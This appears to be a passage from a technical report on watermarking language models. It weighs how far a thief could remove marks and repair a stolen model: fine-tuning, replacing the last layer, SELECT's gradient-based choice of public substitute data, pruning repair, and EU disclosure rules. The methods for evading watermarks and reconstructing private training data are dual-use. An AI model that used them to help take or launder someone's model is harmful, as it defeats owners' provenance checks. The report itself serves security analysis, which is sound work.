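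Halving the strength of the bias still left perplexity more than twice that of the unmarked model, and halving it again made the mark undetectable. Hwang and colleagues instead favour a green token only when its score is already close to the highest. If "cat" scores 5.0, "dog" 4.7 and "table" 1.0, and the last two are green, an ordinary green list raises both, while theirs raises only "dog". Two of their better settings raised perplexity by just 2% and 4%. Such a mark is too faint to detect in one short answer, so the owner pools the answers to as many as 1,000 questions. The mark remained detectable after several changes to the model, including fine-tuning on public conversations in French. The French test is demanding because a real attacker wouldn't know to choose that language. Their quality scores, however, are for the marked models before those changes.

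Claims about removal have the same weakness, because an attacker's model can pass general tests and still have lost something valuable, particularly a skill that came from data the attacker doesn't have. The most useful evidence is a side experiment in which te Lintelo and colleagues fine-tuned unmarked models for 600 steps on web pages and on public questions with answers. Their removal attack used the same recipe but ran for longer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

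| Skill tested | OLMoE | DeepSeek | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −1.3 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Common sense | +2.2 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Programming | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Following instructions | −2.2 | −1.8 | −1.9 |
| School mathematics | −4.3 | −3.7 | −3.4 |

Training on general text did little harm to general knowledge and common sense. The losses were all within five points and were mostly in mathematics and following instructions, which developers usually teach with specially prepared examples after training a model on web text. But the attack that used this method left every mark detectable across many texts, and a stronger attack would probably cause larger losses.

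An attacker could delete the OpenStamp watermark by wiping the model's last layer and training a new one, but Bakshi and colleagues argue that restoring the lost ability is hard because developers rely on large curated datasets and complex training. They tested this by training a new last layer on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The watermarked model's writing had a perplexity of 15.1. With the new layer, perplexity was 78,529 after training on 80 million tokens and 352 after 800 million.

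This shows that the attack takes a lot of training, but not that it would take less with the developer's data. Bakshi and colleagues didn't train the same layer on the same amount of curated text, which would have distinguished between the two explanations. Perplexity was still falling steeply when they stopped. Because the rest of the network stayed fixed, the training couldn't get stuck in a poor local minimum, so a longer run might well have lowered perplexity much further on public text alone. In this case, computation may have been the limiting factor.

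MEraser offers better support for their view. When Zhang and colleagues increased the repair data for the UTF-marked Mistral from 600 conversations to 1,000, three of four test scores rose by one or two points and the fourth fell by one. The model remained almost nine points below its starting level on the test with the largest loss, so adding more conversations of the same sort did not restore that skill, at least in such small numbers.

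None of these experiments used a model that was valuable because of its private, specialised training data. Suppose someone steals a model that a hospital trained on its own patient notes. Fine-tuning it on web pages might weaken the watermark and leave the model's English intact, but ruin its ability to interpret the notes. The removal would count as successful on every general test described here, even though the model would have lost the ability that made it worth stealing.

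## Finding public substitutes for private training data

If someone steals a hospital's model but not the patient notes it was trained on, the thief can study how the notes changed the model and search public text for examples that would have changed it in much the same way. Keeping the notes private then protects the model only if no such examples exist or the thief can't recognise them.

### Choosing texts by their gradients

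Companies often fine-tune a public language model on private data and release the new weights. Anyone can then compare the weights from before and after fine-tuning. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SELECT that uses this comparison to look for public texts that would have moved the weights in the same direction as the private data.

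The searcher has no private examples, so they first use the released model to label a pool of public text. If the model sorts news into four topics, it will assign even a Wikipedia passage about a medieval king to one of them. Most of these passages are useless for training a news classifier, and the later steps should discard them.

SELECT then computes a gradient for each labelled text. The gradient measures how the model's error on that text would change if each weight changed slightly, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let *g*(*x*) be the step that text *x* would cause, θ₀ the public base weights and θ₁ the released ones. From the pool *D*, the method looks for the set *B* of a chosen size that maximises

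Σ *g*(*x*) · (θ₁ − θ₀), summed over the texts *x* in *B*.

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. The result is large when the texts together push the base weights towards the released ones.

Checking every possible set would take too long, so SELECT builds one greedily, adding whichever text most improves the total so far. Suppose a model has only two weights and fine-tuning moved both by 1, so the target direction is (1, 1). Two nearly identical sports stories would each cause a step of (3, 1), and a business story would cause a step of (0, 2). The sports stories have the highest individual scores, but together they give (6, 2), which is not in the target direction. Combining one sports story with the business story instead gives (3, 3), which is.

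By the formula, the two sports stories would still score higher, 8 to 6, because a plain sum rewards the length of a step as well as its direction. The greedy search therefore presumably compares directions. The difference matters in practice. When Morris and colleagues trained a news classifier on the texts with the highest individual scores, it did worse than one trained on random texts.

A text's gradient also changes during training, and someone searching for substitute data has only the initial and final weights. Morris and colleagues therefore create artificial intermediate models by interpolating linearly between the two. To save computation, they use only the gradients of the model's last layer and compress them.

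### How well the substitutes work

In the main tests, the private data was 10,000 examples from one of three public datasets, and the released model was a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights. SELECT picked 1,000 texts from 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Morris and colleagues trained one model on those texts and another on 1,000 random passages, using the released model to label both sets. The last column shows how much of the distance between random texts and the true data SELECT covered.

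| Task | Random texts | SELECT | True data | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 news topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% | 64% |
| DBPedia, 14 kinds of subject | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% | 41% |
| IMDB, positive or negative film reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 33% |

The substitutes helped on all three tasks, but none of the resulting models came within five points of the model trained on the true data. But that comparison is unfair to SELECT because the true set was ten times as large. Another experiment helps separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its kind. Morris and colleagues again chose 1,000 texts, but from different pools, including other texts from the task's own dataset.

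| Task | Own dataset | Wikipedia passages | Web passages | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 81.8% | 79.2% | 74.4% | 36.3% |
| DBPedia | 60.3% | 59.4% | 48.9% | 11.3% |
| IMDB | 75.6% | 64.8% | 67.1% | 67.5% |

On DBPedia, texts of exactly the right kind raised accuracy by less than a point over Wikipedia passages. Almost all of the remaining 28-point gap must therefore come from the smaller number of texts or from the method. DBPedia is itself derived from Wikipedia, so the substitutes were already similar to the task's own texts. On IMDB, texts of the right kind raised accuracy by almost 11 points over Wikipedia passages, about two thirds of the gap between those passages and the full training set. Even reviews from another film site recovered only a small part of those 11 points.

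The selected texts were useful even though they were not much like the private ones. SELECT's news texts had a distance in meaning of 1.07 from the true data, compared with 1.11 for random texts. The distance fell to 0.685 when Morris and colleagues replaced the selected texts with real ones. SELECT did better when more of the private data had leaked into the pool, which suggests that it can help locate the original examples if they are public.

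Morris and colleagues also fine-tuned two small Llama models on ordinary web text instead of a classification task. For the three-billion-weight model, random texts gave a perplexity of 3.31, SELECT gave 2.30 and the true data gave 2.01, so SELECT closed 78% of the gap between random texts and the true data. For the one-billion-weight model, SELECT reached 2.61, but choosing the texts most predictable to the model gave 2.63. SELECT's more complex search added almost nothing there, probably because the pool already resembled the private data.

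These tests cover only fine-tuning small models on small datasets, so they provide little evidence about reconstructing the trillions of tokens used to pretrain a large model. The results may understate what a thief with a web-scale corpus could find, since the pools in these tests held at most 100,000 texts. On the other hand, Morris and colleagues used a validation set to pick the best version of each retrained model, which a thief with no true data could not do.

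The searcher must also have the base weights. An owner who trains a model from scratch and never publishes an earlier version gives the searcher nothing to compare the model with. Knowing which training algorithm the owner used matters much less. SELECT clearly beat random choice in every combination of three algorithms that Morris and colleagues tried.

A thief could most simply use these texts by labeling them with the stolen model and training the public base model on them, which would avoid copying the marked weights. The thief could also use them to repair a stolen model after removing its mark. Morris and colleagues did not test watermarked models. If the owner embedded a mark during fine-tuning, part of the difference between the base and fine-tuned weights would come from the mark, so the mark would also influence which texts SELECT chooses. Still, public texts that move the weights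 in the same general direction are unlikely to teach a model a particular set of secret answers.

Two newer methods could help a thief decide where to search. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and ranks the tokens whose scores changed most, to show what the fine-tuning was about. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of text in the fine-tuning data. Like SELECT, it creates intermediate models and measures which examples would push them towards the released weights.

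In WARP's tests, the estimated share of each category was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT, a small language model, and 10.4 for a small GPT-2. Guessing equal shares would have been off by 15.4. A thief could use WARP to estimate how much text to use from each known category, but would still need sample texts from the source of the private data, because WARP can't supply missing ones.

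### Broad web text

Developers can repair some kinds of damage to a large language model without the exact web pages it was trained on. The best evidence comes from pruning whole parts of a model to make it smaller. Pruning usually harms the model, and developers then train what remains to reproduce the original model's answers. They can easily measure how much of the original's ability returns because its scores are known.

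NVIDIA researchers usually repaired pruned models with the original training data, but they had no access to the data behind Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral NeMo 12B. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that they used one of NVIDIA's own curated datasets instead. They made one small Llama by narrowing its layers and another by deleting half the layers. The table gives scores after the repair, before any instruction training.

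| Test | Llama 8B | Narrowed to 4.5B | Half the layers deleted | Mistral 12B | Narrowed to 8.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.3% | 60.5% | 58.7% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Common sense | 77.3% | 73.5% | 72.1% | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| School mathematics | 48.6% | 41.2% | 16.8% | 56.4% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 42.3% | 32.4% | 30.7% | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| Tokens used for repair | – | 94 billion | 94 billion | – | 380 billion |

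The smaller Mistral matched its original on most of these tests with a third fewer weights. The narrowed Llama lost nearly half its weights and still scored within five points of its original on general knowledge and common sense. Repairing it took 94 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained the original. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies the same approach to a Polish model, states that this family of methods requires less than 3% of the original pretraining data.

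The original models gave poorer guidance on NVIDIA's text than on the kind they were trained on. Sreenivas and colleagues attribute this to differences in how often words and word fragments appear. They solved the problem by first training each original model on about 100 billion tokens of NVIDIA's text, which added computation but required no private data from Meta or Mistral.

When Bakshi and colleagues tried to replace a watermarked model's last layer, they used less than a hundredth as much text as NVIDIA used for either small Llama, so they may well have stopped too early. But NVIDIA's collection was carefully prepared, and Sreenivas and colleagues did not repeat the repair with ordinary web pages. The results therefore show that another company's good data can replace the owner's, but not that any public text can.

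A thief would also need considerable computing power for a repair of this size. NVIDIA used 32 servers with eight H100 processors each. Most watermark removal should require much less, because the thief changes the weights without deleting large parts of the model. In the earlier tests with ordinary web pages, lighter fine-tuning also did little harm to general knowledge.

### Instruction and reasoning data

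Examples prepared to teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems are harder to replace than web pages. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested how well public sets of instructions could repair models that had lost a quarter of their layers. The tests were mainly limited to one processor and a moderate amount of data.

The source of the answers mattered more than the source of the questions. After training on Alpaca, a public instruction set, a pruned Llama kept about 65% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests. It kept 91% when trained on the same questions with new answers written by the unpruned Llama. On tasks that required writing out a solution, the pruned models mostly stayed below 65% of their original performance, even with the new answers.

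A thief with a working stolen model can have it answer public questions before trying to remove the watermark. This makes the owner's private answers less valuable, because the model can produce similar ones. As in distillation, though, these answers may carry a text-bias watermark into the repaired model.

Even training on the right questions did not fully restore the pruned models' ability to do school mathematics. Shrestha and colleagues trained all the weights of three pruned models on GSM8K, a public set of mathematics problems, using the unpruned models' solutions. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, and Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

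Missing layers are a more likely explanation for these results than a lack of private data, because the training questions matched the test almost perfectly. In some models, deleting even one layer made them worse at sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where they had to produce only the first token of the answer. The damage from a watermark attack that leaves every layer in place may be easier to repair.

Shrestha and colleagues also tested the public version of a Llama model from which NVIDIA had deleted half the layers. After they fine-tuned it on answers to questions from Dolci, another instruction set, it solved 23.9% of the GSM8K problems. They take this to suggest that even repair training on 94 billion tokens had not restored its reasoning. But Sreenivas and colleagues reported 71.1% for the same pruned model after training it on mathematics, code and instructions, followed by two rounds of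 training on preferred answers. The instruction-trained version of the original Llama scored 83.8%.

Better data may not account for the whole 47-point difference, because the test conditions differed and NVIDIA's training was more extensive. NVIDIA's result still shows that the pruned model could learn much more mathematics than it had learned from Dolci alone. Programming ability recovered less. On one code-writing test, the same model reached 42.7% and the narrowed version 47.0%, compared with 72.6% for the original.

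Keeping this kind of data secret probably has some value for an owner, but less than you might expect from the cost of preparing it. Questions are easy to find, the stolen model can answer many of them, and a rival company may have equally good examples. A poorly equipped thief may instead lack the skill to combine these questions, answers and examples. A direct test would repair one marked model with its owner's examples and another with public examples, using the same amount of training, but none of these studies did this.

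### Closed domains

Medical records, internal company documents and rare industrial measurements may be harder to replace because similar examples may never have appeared on the web. SELECT can only choose examples from its pool. When Morris and colleagues gave it film reviews to replace DBPedia's descriptions of companies, plants and other subjects, the resulting model's accuracy was 11.3%, compared with about 7% for guessing among 14 classes. The released model labelled every review, but labelled film reviews still weren't useful for learning to recognise descriptions of plants.

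Patient notes are probably closer to public text than film reviews are to DBPedia. Medical articles and textbooks use much of the same vocabulary, although they rarely contain the abbreviations and unfinished sentences found in notes. The 11-point advantage of real IMDB reviews over Wikipedia passages may be a better guide to the loss from using public text, but it comes from a single easy task with two possible answers, so we can't use it to estimate how much of a medical model's ability would return.

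The thief might also use the stolen model to generate imitation patient notes. This approach has produced good substitutes for small photographs, and useful questions and answers for training language models. The generated notes could still omit a rare disease or repeat the model's mistakes, and without real patient records the thief would have trouble noticing either problem.

The owner's protection in this case depends as much on what other people have published as on keeping its own data secret. If a second hospital releases a large set of similar notes, the watermark in the first hospital's model may become easier to remove, even though the first hospital's files are still secure.

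### What European law requires developers to disclose

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027. The rule covers models such as those behind chatbots, including open ones, but would not normally cover a hospital's specialised image classifier.

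The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what a developer must disclose about training data. The summaries are meant mainly to help people enforce their copyright and other rights, but an attacker could also read them. The requirements vary with the source of the data.

| Kind of data | What the developer must disclose | What may stay private |
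|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, and a general description of the rest | Which individual works it used |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content, the crawler's name and the collection dates | The other domains, and individual pages |
| Commercially licensed data | Whether it has such licences, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video | The names of the datasets and licensors |
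| Other private datasets from third parties | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | The names of the rest |
| Synthetic data | Names of any marketed models that produced it, and some information about other models | The generated examples |

A public dataset counts as large if it supplies more than 3% of all the public data of its type. Smaller companies may list only the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer. Developers don't have to give the exact mix of sources, and they can report the total size as one of three broad bands. For text, the highest band begins at 10 trillion tokens. Maynard compared a set of these summaries and found that GPT-5.5 and an open model with three billion weights were both in that band.

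A thief could use a full list of major websites to find similar text, but developers have so far disclosed much less. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five documents to assess for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, including one from Microsoft that was not labelled as a summary. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

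By August, when the EU gained the power to enforce the rule, the number of public summaries had risen to 39, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). No developer had named the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without giving the version. That omission matters much less to a thief, who needs only similar text, than to a publisher trying to find out whether a company used its articles.

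OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical in this respect. The only dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl. Where the template asks for domains, OpenAI lists categories such as research repositories, legal resources and community sites. It describes private third-party data only as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts", and says experienced professionals created examples of real-world work. It names three of its earlier models as sources of synthetic data, but gives no examples of what they produced.

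Even when a developer complies fully with the law, its least replaceable data remains the most private. Blankvoort and colleagues gave Bria AI an A for the usefulness of its summary, although the company had to disclose relatively little because it had trained its model entirely on licensed data. The template's questions about user data also exclude customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

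Enforcement has begun, and companies that don't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked about copyright. Further pressure may lead developers to publish the missing lists of websites. Those lists would make it easier to find substitutes for web text, but developers could still keep their licensed archives and expert-written examples private.
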